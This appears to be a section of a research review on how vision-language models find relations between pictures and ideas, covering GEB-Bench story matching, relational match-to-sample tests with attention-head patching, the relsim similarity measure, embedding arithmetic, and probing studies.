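The 32B model named almost twice as many stories correctly as the 4B model, but the two scored the same on scene-to-story matching. With 210 questions, each matching score has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

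The earlier version of the paper found the same pattern without pictures. Qwen2.5-14B named 43.8 per cent of the stories correctly, compared with 16.5 per cent for the 7B model, but both matched 34.7 per cent of stories to the right mathematical statement. Size is not the only thing that can improve matching, because the newest models in the study did far better than any Qwen model.

Cluttered pictures make the structure harder to name. The earlier version used seven pictures of increasing complexity for each structure, from a bare diagram to a deliberately cluttered photograph. GPT-5.5's naming accuracy fell from 84 to 65 per cent, and GPT-5.2's from 84 to 59 per cent. The small Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy did not fall, but it was poor at every level.

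Clutter could explain why a model mislabels a scene. It is a weaker explanation for errors on questions where the model had already labelled the scene correctly. However, a list of four structures can help a model find a pattern it would otherwise overlook among the details.

### Which relation is meant

A chessboard repeats when shifted, alternates between two colours, and looks the same in a mirror, so "tiling", "alternation" and "symmetry" can each describe it. *Unicode Analogies* (Spratley, 2023), a set of visual puzzles, also emphasises that forming a concept from an image depends on context.

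In naming questions, the list supplies much of that context. It defines every structure, and in the earlier version some entries also explained how a structure differs from similar ones. The entry for aperiodic tiling, a pattern that covers a surface without repeating exactly, contrasts it with tiling, spirals and three other structures. The matching questions contain no definitions, so a model may match badly because it has not inferred that these 25 structures are the relevant ones, even if it can recognise them all.

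The stories add to this problem because most of them carry the structure in their form, which a reader who follows only the plot will miss. Recursion stories mark the start and end of each nested tale with fixed phrases. In a self-reference story, the first letters of the sentences spell out the title, and the title describes this pattern.

The matching prompt in the earlier version said that the right story "is told in a way that" has the picture's structure, which hints at form rather than plot. But in an early pilot, a plot misled GPT-5.5 even when it had the full list. It labelled a self-reference story "convergence", apparently because the characters all follow a trail to the same ferry, which is fair to describe as convergence.

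In some stories, the plot itself contains the structure. One example is the story for the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more items than places, at least two items must share a place. The story has 13 guests and 12 months, so at least two guests must have been born in the same month. A model therefore can't simply ignore the plot of every story.

Adding the list of 25 structures to the matching prompt would show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing which relations count. If a model's score rose close to the score its own labels would give, the model could match by structure once it knew the options. If the score barely changed, the difficulty would be in making the comparison.

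Another approach is to show two different scenes with the same structure, so the model can discard relations that appear in only one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with naming questions and found no reliable improvement in any of five models. That test had only 25 items per condition, and the models already had the list. A second scene might help more with matching, where nothing else indicates which relation is meant.

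### When the label itself is doubtful

Some scenes may not have a single correct label. Zhang and colleagues use a painting of the room it hangs in as an example of recursion. But in the earlier version of the benchmark, a similar painting in a temple hall is labeled self-reference, and GPT-5.5 lost the point for answering "recursion". The intended difference is that the temple painting refers back to the hall only once, while recursion continues through smaller and smaller copies. A viewer could easily miss this, or reasonably expect the painted hall to contain a painting too.

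Other structures are hard to show in any picture. A picture shows only a small part of an aperiodic tiling, which is not enough to tell whether the pattern ever repeats. When shown a diagram of one, GPT-5.5 answered "symmetry", which fits the regular stars in the visible part. In the last round of checks on new scenes, all nine of the image generator's attempts at aperiodic tiling also failed.

The models' mistakes also suggest that some items are doubtful. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both mislabelled an item in the earlier version, they chose the same wrong label 80 per cent of the time, although there were usually 24 wrong labels available. The simplest explanation is that many of these items resemble the structure that both models chose, though similar training could also lead two models to make the same mistake.

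When Zhang and colleagues had a model review the finished collection, it gave only 39.0 per cent of the scenes a unique label that matched the intended one. People also reviewed labels, but with assistance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had labelled the items on their own. People did not attempt the matching task, so there is no human score to show whether they would choose the official story, or even agree on one.

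Restricting the test to items with agreed labels should remove most of the doubtful questions, but it leaves very few questions overall. The smallest such subset has 31 of the 210 questions (14.8 per cent), so a score on it has a margin of error of about 15 to 18 points. That is small enough to detect a gap as large as GPT-5.2's, but too large to measure one the size of GPT-5.5's with any confidence.

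The review of the scenes gives another way to estimate how much of the gap would survive. Suppose that a model matched every clearly labelled scene correctly and guessed on all the others. With 39 per cent of scenes clearly labelled, it would score

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.25 ≈ 54 per cent

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 43.2 and 41.6 per cent even when they had labelled everything correctly, so doubtful scenes are unlikely to explain all their errors. If they did at least as well as chance on the doubtful scenes, they matched at most about 72 and 68 per cent of the clear ones. At least 28 points of the gap would then remain for GPT-5.2, and 32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The remaining gaps could be larger, because the questions a model labels correctly probably include a larger share of clear scenes than usual. They could be smaller if a wrong story often fitted a doubtful scene better than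 the official one, since the models would then score below chance on those scenes.

The newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored well above 54 per cent. Doubtful scenes could account for all their errors, so the evidence that these models fail to match structures they can name is much weaker.

Surface cues, such as a shared subject, could also affect the scores. The right story might stand out from the others for reasons unrelated to the picture. Withholding the image would test for this, and Zhang and colleagues describe such a control but report no results from it.

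### Applying a change in another form

The earlier version of the paper includes a small pilot that combines matching with the kind of task in VisAnalog. The model sees a diagram before and after a structural change, such as a regular pattern gaining one flaw. It also gets a story or mathematical statement with the structure of the first diagram, and has to choose the one that results from the same change. There were 36 questions of each kind, with these results in per cent:

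| Model | Recognising the change | Choosing the mathematical statement | Choosing the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

All four models usually recognised the change, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly above chance when choosing a story. The samples are small and, as before, it is unclear which of a story's many relations the change applies to.

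The pilot also suggests that matching may not depend on naming. One change turned a diagram of a cycle, in which events lead back to the start, into a strange loop, in which climbing through levels leads back to the bottom. The six models tested chose the right mathematical statement in all 36 attempts but named the changed diagram correctly in only 22. Claude Opus 4.8 never named it correctly, yet got all six of its matching questions right.

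The opposite happened with diagrams of a symmetrical pattern gaining a flaw. The models named them correctly in 69 of 72 attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right statement only once in six. A model can evidently match a structure without naming it, perhaps by ruling out the other options, so a correct name doesn't reliably show how the model makes the match.

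## Relational match-to-sample: choosing between the same objects and the same relation

When a model picks the wrong story in GEB-Bench, it is hard to tell why. Relational match-to-sample can make the reason clearer by offering only two options. One repeats the relation in the samples with new objects, and the other repeats the objects without the relation. In October 2026, Minegishi and colleagues published results for 21 vision-language models on this task. They also examined the internal workings of some of the models to see how those models chose.

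### From chimpanzees to children

The psychologist David Premack described the original task in 1983. The solver sees a pair of things and chooses between two other pairs. If the options are XX and YZ, the right choice is XX after AA and YZ after BC. Neither option contains anything from the first pair, so the solver has to match "same" with "same" or "different" with "different".

Ordinary matching, in which the solver sees A and picks another A, is much easier than relational matching. *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* (Shivaram, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that pigeons and honeybees can learn it. In Premack's experiments, three chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" passed the relational task, and two that had not learned them failed. Baboons can also pass, but in one study only 6 of 28 did, each after at least 15,400 trials.

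Young children also find the task hard. Christie and Gentner (2014) tested the "same" half of it in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*. Two- and three-year-olds performed at chance, and four-year-olds chose the matching relation 65 per cent of the time. Shivaram and colleagues got similar results from four-year-olds on the full task, although other laboratories have found that children fail it until they are five or older. Shivaram and colleagues suggest that their simple, familiar shapes and neatly aligned pairs may have helped the children.

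A harder version adds an option that shares an object with the sample. After two squares, for instance, the child chooses between two triangles (the relational match) and a square with a circle (the object match). Christie and Gentner (2007), in *Relational Similarity in Identity Relation*, asked some people which option was more like the sample. They told others that the sample was "a truffet" and asked which option was also a truffet. People chose the relational match this often, in per cent:

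| Age | "More like" | "Also a truffet" |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ years | 17 | 68 |
| 8½ years | 34 | 84 |
| Adults | 69 | 91 |

Psychologists call the change with age the relational shift. The made-up word had a large effect at every age, perhaps because it prompted people to look for what the pictures had in common.

Comparing two samples also helps children choose the relational match. Christie and Gentner (2010), in *Where Hypotheses Come From*, showed three- and four-year-olds animals in unfamiliar arrangements, such as a black cat above an identical white one, and gave each arrangement a made-up name. Children who saw one sample chose the relational match 14 per cent of the time. Those who saw two samples side by side and were invited to compare them chose it 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw the two samples separately, without the invitation, chose it 13 per cent of the time.

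The shift differs between countries. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* (Carstensen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a related task, three-year-olds in the United States favour objects, those in China favour relations, and those in South Korea favour neither. A child who picks the object may therefore be able to see the relation but not expect it to matter.

### What the models saw

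Minegishi and colleagues used the version with an object match, two samples and a made-up label. Each picture normally shows a row of three shapes. Within a sample, all three are circles, triangles or squares, but their colours and sizes can vary. Colour and size each follow one of five patterns:

- AAA: all the same
- AAB: the last one differs
- ABA: the middle one differs
- ABB: the first one differs
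- ABC: all different

Each relation combines a colour pattern with a size pattern, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 relations. With three colours and three sizes, there are 27 colour sequences and 27 size sequences, so the full set has 27 × 27 = 729 trials.

In the study's main illustration, the samples are a row of blue circles and a row of red triangles, each in the order small, large, small. The relational match is a row of green squares with the same size pattern. The object match combines a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but doesn't follow the pattern. The prompt says that both samples are "a XXX" and asks which option is also a XXX.

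The relational match always has a new shape, but it can't always have new colours and sizes. If a pattern needs two colours or two sizes, the first sample uses two of the three available, so the match has to reuse at least one. In the main illustration, the relational match repeats the samples' sizes in order, so its layout is much the same as theirs. A model could choose it based on layout, without representing the pattern as "the middle one differs". Pairing small-large-small samples with a large-small-large match would test this, because the match would keep the pattern but change the layout.

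### Why the study reports a preference

Minegishi and colleagues report how often a model chooses the relational match, and they call this rate a bias rather than an accuracy. They follow the convention in psychology, where the task measures which kind of similarity a solver uses and neither choice counts as wrong.

In Minegishi and colleagues' task, the relation is the better answer because it explains why both samples are a XXX, while no single object can, since the samples never share one. A strong preference for the relation is therefore also evidence of ability. A preference for objects is weaker evidence of inability, as it is with children. Carstensen and colleagues used a truly ambiguous task, in which two pairs of blocks made a toy play music. Both pairs contained the same block, but each also consisted of two different blocks, so either the shared block or the relation could explain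 the music. Korean adults split almost evenly, with 52 per cent choosing the relation.

A model might also favour a particular letter or label. To cancel a preference for "A" or "B", Minegishi and colleagues ran every trial twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results. A model that always answered "A" would therefore score 50 per cent, and one that always matched objects would score 0 per cent. The researchers also chose the label at random from five meaningless strings, such as XXX and QQQ, so that no real word could suggest an answer.

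### Direct answers and written reasoning

The models answered once with an instruction not to reason and once with chain of thought, writing out their reasoning first. They chose the relational match this often, in per cent:

| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
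| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |

The perfect scores rule out guessing and matching by objects, but not every other shortcut. The object match mixes shapes while the samples and the relational match don't, so a model could pick the row with only one shape. Minegishi and colleagues tested this with object matches that also had only one shape, and the scores of six models changed by less than 2 points. All six had originally scored 89 per cent or more, so they were the models that most needed this check.

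Haiku chose the relation in 42.5 per cent of trials overall, but the rate depended heavily on which features varied. It chose the relation 99 per cent of the time when only size varied and 63 per cent when only colour varied. Both varied in 576 of the 729 trials, and the figures imply that it chose the relation only about a third of the time in those. Haiku evidently doesn't have a fixed preference for objects, but it may resort to matching them when the pattern is harder to work out.

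Chain of thought removed that difficulty for Haiku but made little difference to the Qwen3.5 models, and the 4B and 9B versions did slightly worse with it. InternVL3-8B no longer favored object matches but did no better than chance. The comparison is less certain for the closed models, which may reason before answering without showing it. Minegishi and colleagues don't say whether they turned off that hidden reasoning.

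As evidence of reasoning, they publish Claude Opus 4.6's explanation that both samples show "three identical shapes arranged in a row". One sample in that trial had three red circles and the other had three blue triangles, with no variation in colour or size within either sample. Only 9 of the 729 trials are this simple, and the explanation would also fit a model that was looking for a single shape.

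### Model size, number of objects and noise

Larger models generally chose the relation more often. Gemma-4 rose steadily from 26.3 per cent in the smallest version to 100 per cent in the largest. InternVL3 started at chance, fell to 28.9 per cent at 8 billion parameters, and then rose to 54.1 per cent at 14 billion and 100 per cent at 38 billion.

Minegishi and colleagues compare this to the relational shift in children. The likeness is loose, because only four of the 21 models clearly preferred objects when answering directly: GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku, Gemma-4-E2B and InternVL3-8B. The smallest InternVL3 and Qwen3.5 models had no preference. Nobody gave this version of the task to people. The closest human score may be the 60 per cent for preschoolers who compared two named samples, although those children saw animals and were invited to compare them.

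Adding objects to each picture also raised the scores of models that had not already reached the maximum score. As the number of objects increased from 2 to 20, InternVL3-14B's score rose from 10 to 83 per cent and Gemma-4-E4B's from 53 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 48 per cent with 2 objects to 23 per cent with 3, then rose to 67 per cent with 20. Each of these figures comes from only 50 trials.

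The researchers suggest that a pattern stands out more when it covers more objects. That may be true even if the model doesn't use relations between objects. Shivaram and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons and three- and four-year-olds failed with pairs but succeeded with 16 items. A common explanation is that they responded to how varied the whole display looked. A model could use the same cue, since a row of 20 identical circles looks more uniform than two circles do.

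Random variation in colour and size had the opposite effect. At the strongest setting, Gemma-4-26B fell from about 100 to 92 per cent, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B from about 75 to 50. InternVL3-8B, which already preferred objects, fell from about 25 to 10 per cent. The noise did not alter shapes, so a model could still match by shape while the pattern became harder to see.

Minegishi and colleagues say the noise leaves each object's category unchanged. This is true for size, but they also note that strong colour noise makes colours ambiguous and can turn green into something closer to yellow. Some of the drop may therefore occur because the pattern is no longer clearly there.

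### Matching by number

Because the best models scored perfectly on colour and size, Minegishi and colleagues tried a different relation, in which the two samples share only the number of objects. For example, if the samples are three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match is three green circles and the object match is five red squares.

Without chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right number 99.0 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 82.5 per cent. Among the open models, InternVL3-38B reached 98.4 per cent, but Gemma-4-26B scored 57.0 per cent, down from 99.7 per cent on the patterns. A model's preference for one relation therefore poorly predicts its preference for another. Similarly, Christie and Gentner noted in 2007 that the relational shift in children seems to come at different ages in different domains.

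These scores don't show whether a model miscounted or preferred the familiar squares. Asking the model to count the objects in each picture would help distinguish these explanations.

### How the pictures are grouped inside a model

To see how models choose, Minegishi and colleagues first examined the embeddings of the four pictures at each layer of the models. They measured how similar the embeddings were in each of the six possible pairs, then compared these similarities with two templates. In the relation template, the relational match is similar to both samples and all other pairs are dissimilar. The object template is the same, but with the object match in place of the relational match.

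In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the early layers fitted the object template better, while the later layers fitted the relation template better. The switch came about 45 per cent of the way through the 4B model and 30 per cent of the way through the 9B model. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) had already used relational match-to-sample to study vision transformers, which process images without a language model. Minegishi and colleagues note that it also found a perceptual stage followed by a relational one.

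The researchers describe the two patterns as competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations, but their measure of fit exaggerates the contrast. Each template marks a different two of the six pairs as similar, so the templates have a correlation of −0.5. A layer that fitted the object template perfectly would score −0.5 on the relation template. So when one score rises, the other tends to fall, even if the model has no competing circuits.

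How a model groups the pictures also doesn't determine what it chooses. Qwen3.5-0.8B grouped them by objects at every layer, but it chose the object match only half the time. It may have been unable to turn the grouping into an answer, or it may have favoured one letter.

### Changing a single attention head

A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. Minegishi and colleagues did this with attention heads, small components within each layer that bring information from earlier parts of the input to the current position. The method, called activation patching, works as follows:

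1. Run a trial in which the relational match is option A.
2. Run it again with the options swapped, so that the relational match is option B.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the output of one head, at the point where the model is about to answer, with its output from the second run.
4. Measure how much the model's preference for A over B changes.

If replacing the head's output pushes the model away from A, that head was helping it choose the relational match. If the replacement pushes the model towards A, the researchers count the head as supporting the object match.

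Most heads made almost no difference. In Gemma-4-26B, the strongest relational head was in the second-to-last of 30 layers, and the strongest object head was near the middle. Replacing the relational head's output lowered the log-odds of the relational answer by 1.02, dividing the odds by about 2.8. Odds of 99 to 1 would fall to about 36 to 1, so the model would still choose the relation about 97 per cent of the time.

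In five other models, the strongest relational head lowered the log-odds by 0.32 to 1.36. In Gemma-4-31B, it lowered them by 11.7, which divides the odds by more than 100,000. In all seven models, the strongest relational head was in the second half of the layers.

The researchers then switched off the heads in Gemma-4-26B by setting their output to zero. The results come from 30 trials in both orders, in per cent:

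| Heads switched off | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Top relational head only | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Top three relational heads | 50.0 | 100.0 |

These three heads are therefore necessary for the model's direct answers on these trials. Comparing embeddings could not have shown this causal dependence.

It is less clear what the heads do. Swapping the options changes both where the relational match is and whether the right answer is "A" or "B", so a head that only carried the chosen letter to the output would have the same effect as one that compared the patterns. Heads so close to the end of the model might well only carry the letter. The researchers could check by switching off the same three heads while the model answers an easy A-or-B question, such as which picture contains a green square. If the model failed that too, the heads would have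 a more general role than comparing relations.

The fall to exactly 50 per cent also fits poorly with two competing circuits. If switching off the relational heads left the object circuit to determine the answer, the model should choose the object match and score well below 50 per cent. Instead, it scored as it would if it had no preference or always gave the same letter.

With chain of thought, the model made no mistakes even without the three heads. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that it reaches the answer by another route when it writes out its reasoning, but they do not explain that route. The model could evidently still identify the pattern and describe it well enough to choose correctly, so the heads are not the only place where it represents the relation. They may matter mainly when the model has to answer immediately.

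### The same heads on ARC puzzles

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the relational heads matter outside this task. They switched off the top three while two Gemma-4 models solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, shown as coloured grids (66 puzzles for the 26B model and 80 for the 31B model). In both models, accuracy fell more than when they switched off three random heads.

The intact 26B model got only about 23 per cent of whole grids right, so the researchers counted correct cells instead, giving zero to any grid of the wrong size. This measure can detect smaller changes, but a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the rule, since it might have made the grid the wrong size or misplaced some cells. Wang and colleagues found that perception causes many failures on such puzzles, so a drop might also mean that the heads help the model read the grids.

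Random heads are also a weak comparison. The researchers had already found that most heads hardly affect the model's choices, and they excluded the most influential ones from the random sets, so switching off any three important heads might do more damage than switching off three random ones. The strongest object heads would be a better comparison. The paper describes how to switch those off but gives no results for them on ARC.

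### From coloured shapes to real-world concepts

The behavioural result is strong within its narrow range. Several models chose the relation "the first and third are the same colour" over familiar objects every time. That relation holds between objects and is not an attribute of either one. Few tests of association or analogy require such a direct choice between a relation and familiar objects.

In relational match-to-sample, the pictures contain everything a solver needs. The objects are simple and arranged in a row, and the relation is always some combination of "same" and "different". Linking an armadillo to Kevlar requires knowledge that neither picture shows, and the solver must also decide which of many relations matters. Shivaram and colleagues point out that children do worse on relational tasks when the objects are complex or unfamiliar, so coloured shapes are probably close to the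 easiest case. Some models' scores dropped when the relation changed to number, which suggests that even a small change can make the task harder for them.

The internal findings may not carry over either. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* found that information about objects' relative positions comes mainly from the vision encoder and is spread across the whole image, including the background. A relation such as "protects" or "is the national symbol of" presumably depends more on what the language model knows. There is no reason to assume the same few attention heads handle both kinds of relation.

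The test could also use real-world relations. Gentner, Anggoro and Klibanoff (2011) showed children pairs such as a bird and its nest, then tested whether they could extend the idea of a home by choosing a barn for a horse. For a model, the samples could be a bird with a nest and a bee with a hive, and the options a horse with a barn and a bird with a hive. Since horses and barns often appear together in ordinary text, the test would need a third option, such as a horse with a saddle. To choose the barn over the saddle, a model would have to use more than the objects in the samples or how often two things appear together.

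## Relational similarity in image representations

When a model uses a relation between two pictures, that relation may already be in the vision encoder's embeddings, or the language model may supply it later. The match-to-sample results fit the second possibility, since Minegishi and colleagues found that early layers grouped pictures by objects and later layers by relation.

Researchers look for information inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the model's internal numbers. If a model fails a relational task, a probe can help separate three explanations:

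| Explanation | What a probe would find | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The relation is missing | No trace of the relation | A better encoder, or information from elsewhere |
| The relation is present but unused | The relation | A better prompt or more training, with the same encoder |
| The model can recover the relation only through words | Enough to identify the items | Names for the items |

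For relations that the pictures don't show, such as the one between an armadillo and Kevlar, going through words is the normal route.

### A measure of shared logic

A photograph of matches at successive stages of burning looks nothing like one of a banana ripening, but both show something changing through time. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Visual Similarity*, built a measure called relsim that should rate such pictures as similar. They made it in four steps:

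1. **Choosing pictures.** People marked pictures that contained a pattern someone could reuse with other objects. A model trained on their choices then searched LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, and kept 114,881, or about 7 in every 1,000.
2. **Grouping.** Annotators collected 532 groups of two to ten pictures with the same logic. A vision-language model wrote one caption for each group, with placeholders instead of objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". People checked the captions.
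3. **Captioning.** A second model learned from these groups and wrote a caption of the same kind for each of the 114,881 pictures.
4. **Training the measure.** Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, learned to give each picture an embedding close to that of its caption.

The groups matter because, as in GEB-Bench, a single picture could illustrate many patterns, and several pictures together show which one is meant.

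In the last step, the similarity between picture i and caption j is sᵢⱼ = vᵢ·tⱼ/τ, where v and t are their embeddings and τ is a scaling factor that the model learns. For a batch of B pictures, the training minimises the average of

−log[exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢB))]

This value is small when a picture is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions. Since the captions don't name the objects, the model can't use the word "banana" to match a picture of a banana to its caption.

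To test the measure, Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 pictures and had relsim and several older measures find the most similar picture to each in a pool of about 28,000. GPT-4o then rated how far the two pictures shared a logic, from 0 to 10:

| Measure | What it compares | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| relsim | Embeddings trained on the captions without objects | 6.77 |
| CLIP | Embeddings trained to match pictures with ordinary captions | 5.91 |
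| DINO | Embeddings trained on pictures alone | 5.14 |
| LPIPS | Low-level visual features | 4.56 |

People also compared the picture relsim chose with the one each rival chose, in about 900 judgements per rival. They preferred relsim's picture 42.5 to 60.7 per cent of the time, depending on the rival, and otherwise preferred the rival's or saw no difference.

Relsim's lead over CLIP is less than one point. A rating for randomly chosen pictures would show how much of CLIP's 5.91 reflects shared logic. Some captions also describe appearance more than relations. For example, a measure could match pictures captioned "A {object} stands out against gray background" by their grey backgrounds.

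A smaller test shows the difference between the two measures more clearly. Nguyen and colleagues collected 200 pairs of pictures that share an idea, which averaged 0.88 on relsim but 0.66 on CLIP. They then gave image-editing models the first picture of each pair and told them in writing to make a new one with the same idea. The results from three open models scored lower than the real pairs on relsim (0.71 to 0.74) and higher on CLIP (0.79 to 0.87), because the models mostly kept the look of the first picture but lost some of its idea.

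Nguyen and colleagues argue that relational similarity requires knowledge that vision encoders lack. When they trained CLIP and DINO on the same captions as relsim, both improved but still performed worse than it. However, relsim is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has billions of parameters, far more than a typical vision encoder, so size could explain some of the difference.

Qwen's knowledge also didn't help much without the training. When the original model wrote a caption without objects for each picture and the search compared those captions, the average rating was only 4.86. The captions often revealed what the picture showed. Relsim's success therefore shows that a vision-language model can learn to represent shared logic, but not that the model represented it in a usable form before training.

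### Adding and subtracting pictures

An older way to look for relations in embeddings is to do arithmetic with them. If A is to B as C is to D, the step from A to B should equal the step from C to D, so B − A + C should land near D. Suppose a model gave four words these two-number embeddings, with the first number for royalty and the second for gender:

- man = (1, 1)
- woman = (1, 3)
- king = (4, 1)
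- queen = (4, 3)

Man is to woman as king is to queen. Here, woman − man + king = (1 − 1 + 4, 3 − 1 + 1) = (4, 3), which is exactly the vector for "queen". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and the match is only approximate.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tried this with both words and pictures. They took a standard set of word analogies, downloaded about five to ten pictures for each word from Wikimedia Commons, and averaged the pictures' embeddings to represent the concept. The resulting dataset, VisLingA, has 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts.

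An analogy counted as found if D was among the ten concepts closest to B − A + C. Every text model found more than 75 per cent of the analogies, and every vision model found fewer than 45 per cent. The best vision models were still far above the chance rate of about 1.3 per cent.

Many of the concepts are hard to photograph, including "unreasonable", "smartest", and many countries and cities. In a published sample, all five pictures for Oman are credited to the US National Guard Bureau, so they may show little of the country. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that hard-to-photograph concepts explain much of the gap. An analogy like Paris:France::London:UK depends on the relation "capital of", which no picture of Paris shows.

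### Why failed arithmetic does not prove absence

Arithmetic can fail even when the embeddings contain the relation. Add a third number to the example, for how much a picture looks like an old painting. If the pictures of kings were mostly old portraits and the rest were modern photographs, the embeddings might be:

- man = (1, 1, 1)
- woman = (1, 3, 1)
- king = (4, 1, 6)
- queen = (4, 3, 1)

Now woman − man + king = (4, 3, 6). This is 5 units from "queen" but 2 from "king", so the arithmetic gives the wrong answer. The second number still represents gender perfectly, and ignoring the third would make the arithmetic give "queen" again.

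Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, did something similar with a real text model, Llama-2-7b. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, arithmetic on the model's full internal states was right 47 per cent of the time. Filtering those states beforehand, using weights from attention heads that copy word meanings, raised accuracy to 80 per cent.

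Some relations can't pass the test. "Possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, so if one step d represented "opposite", it would have to lead from each word to the other. Then d = −d, which is true only if d is zero, and the two words would have the same embedding.

Success is also ambiguous. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) describes an earlier study of analogies people made up, in which the arithmetic tended to capture the most common answers, but rules based on simple similarity better accounted for the full range of answers.

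Gideoni and colleagues argue that no linear map, a transformation that preserves sums and differences, can convert between the two sets of embeddings. A linear map from words to pictures would carry every word analogy over to the pictures, where many fail. But a vision-language model's projector goes from pictures to words. In the example above, a linear map that drops the third number turns the picture embeddings into the word embeddings exactly. Analogies that hold only in text therefore don't rule out a linear map in the direction these models use.

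Picture arithmetic also works much better when the relation is visible. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, applied it to the coloured grids of ARC puzzles. Using two vision encoders trained only on images, they subtracted the embedding of each "before" grid from that of its "after" grid. They could identify which of 794 puzzles a single difference came from up to 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for raw pixels and 0.13 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the colours so that these no longer identified a puzzle, the encoders still reached 75.5 to 77.5 per cent.

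They then averaged the differences from a puzzle's examples and added the result to the embedding of a new grid. On one set of puzzles, this raised how often the closest candidate was the right answer from about 31 to 62 per cent. These encoders therefore represent at least some visual changes in a form that carries over to new grids, although coloured grids are far simpler than photographs.

Failed arithmetic alone doesn't show that a relation is missing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) provides stronger evidence for CLIP's text encoder, which sums up a caption in a single embedding. The study looked for spatial relations in that embedding with a simple probe and a more flexible one. Neither did as well at any layer as a simple probe that saw only which words the caption contained. The relation therefore seems to have been lost, not just stored in a complicated form. These results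 are for captions, and CLIP's image embeddings could differ.

### Information that the answer leaves out

Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, found that some models failed to use information in their own image embeddings. They tested the models on Bongard problems, in which six pictures follow a rule, six do not, and the solver must assign a new picture to one of the two groups. Their probe averaged the embeddings in each group and chose the group whose average was closer to the new picture's embedding. Random guessing would be right half the time.

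On Bongard-OpenWorld, a set of photographs, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision answered 59.0 per cent of the problems correctly, while the probe answered 84.0 per cent correctly using the model's embeddings. Grouping the pictures differently in the prompt raised the model's score to 79.4 per cent. Training a short addition to the end of the prompt raised it to 94.2 per cent without changing the image embeddings.

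A second set, Bongard HOI, has rules about what a person is doing with an object, such as jumping on a motorcycle. These are closer to relations in Gentner's sense. Phi scored 52.1 per cent and the probe 71.9 per cent. This time, Phi reached only 63.2 per cent with the trained addition. It outscored the probe, with 78.6 per cent, only after Vompa and colleagues adjusted its weights. Phi therefore needed training to use the information in the embeddings.

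Unlike some models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B does not leave information unused. It scored 93.6 per cent on Bongard-OpenWorld, above both its own probe (86.8 per cent) and people (91.0 per cent). All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

Training with language may help put this information into the embeddings. Haim and McNamee used much the same probe on Bongard-OpenWorld, and their encoders, trained without captions, reached at most 59.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems and combined the embeddings differently.

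*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models compared two views of an object. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether the object had turned, and the models usually answered correctly. For rough angles, the probe still recovered much of the information, but the gap between the probe and the models' answers was largest. For exact angles, both did badly. The same model can therefore use a relation well, underuse it or barely represent it, depending on how much precision the question requires.

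### Comparing things that have no name

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models compare pictures better or worse depending on whether the parts being compared have familiar names. A bicycle's pedal has one, for example, but the place where two tubes of its frame meet does not. The model saw a marked point in one picture and chose the matching point from four in another, so chance accuracy was 25 per cent. The test used 11,362 questions about parts with names and 11,792 about parts without.

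They repeated the test with familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, against random squiggles, and with celebrities whom the model could name against invented faces. A probe chose the option whose internal representation was most similar to that of the marked item. Qwen3-VL-8B's results, in per cent, were:

| Items to match | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
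| Parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

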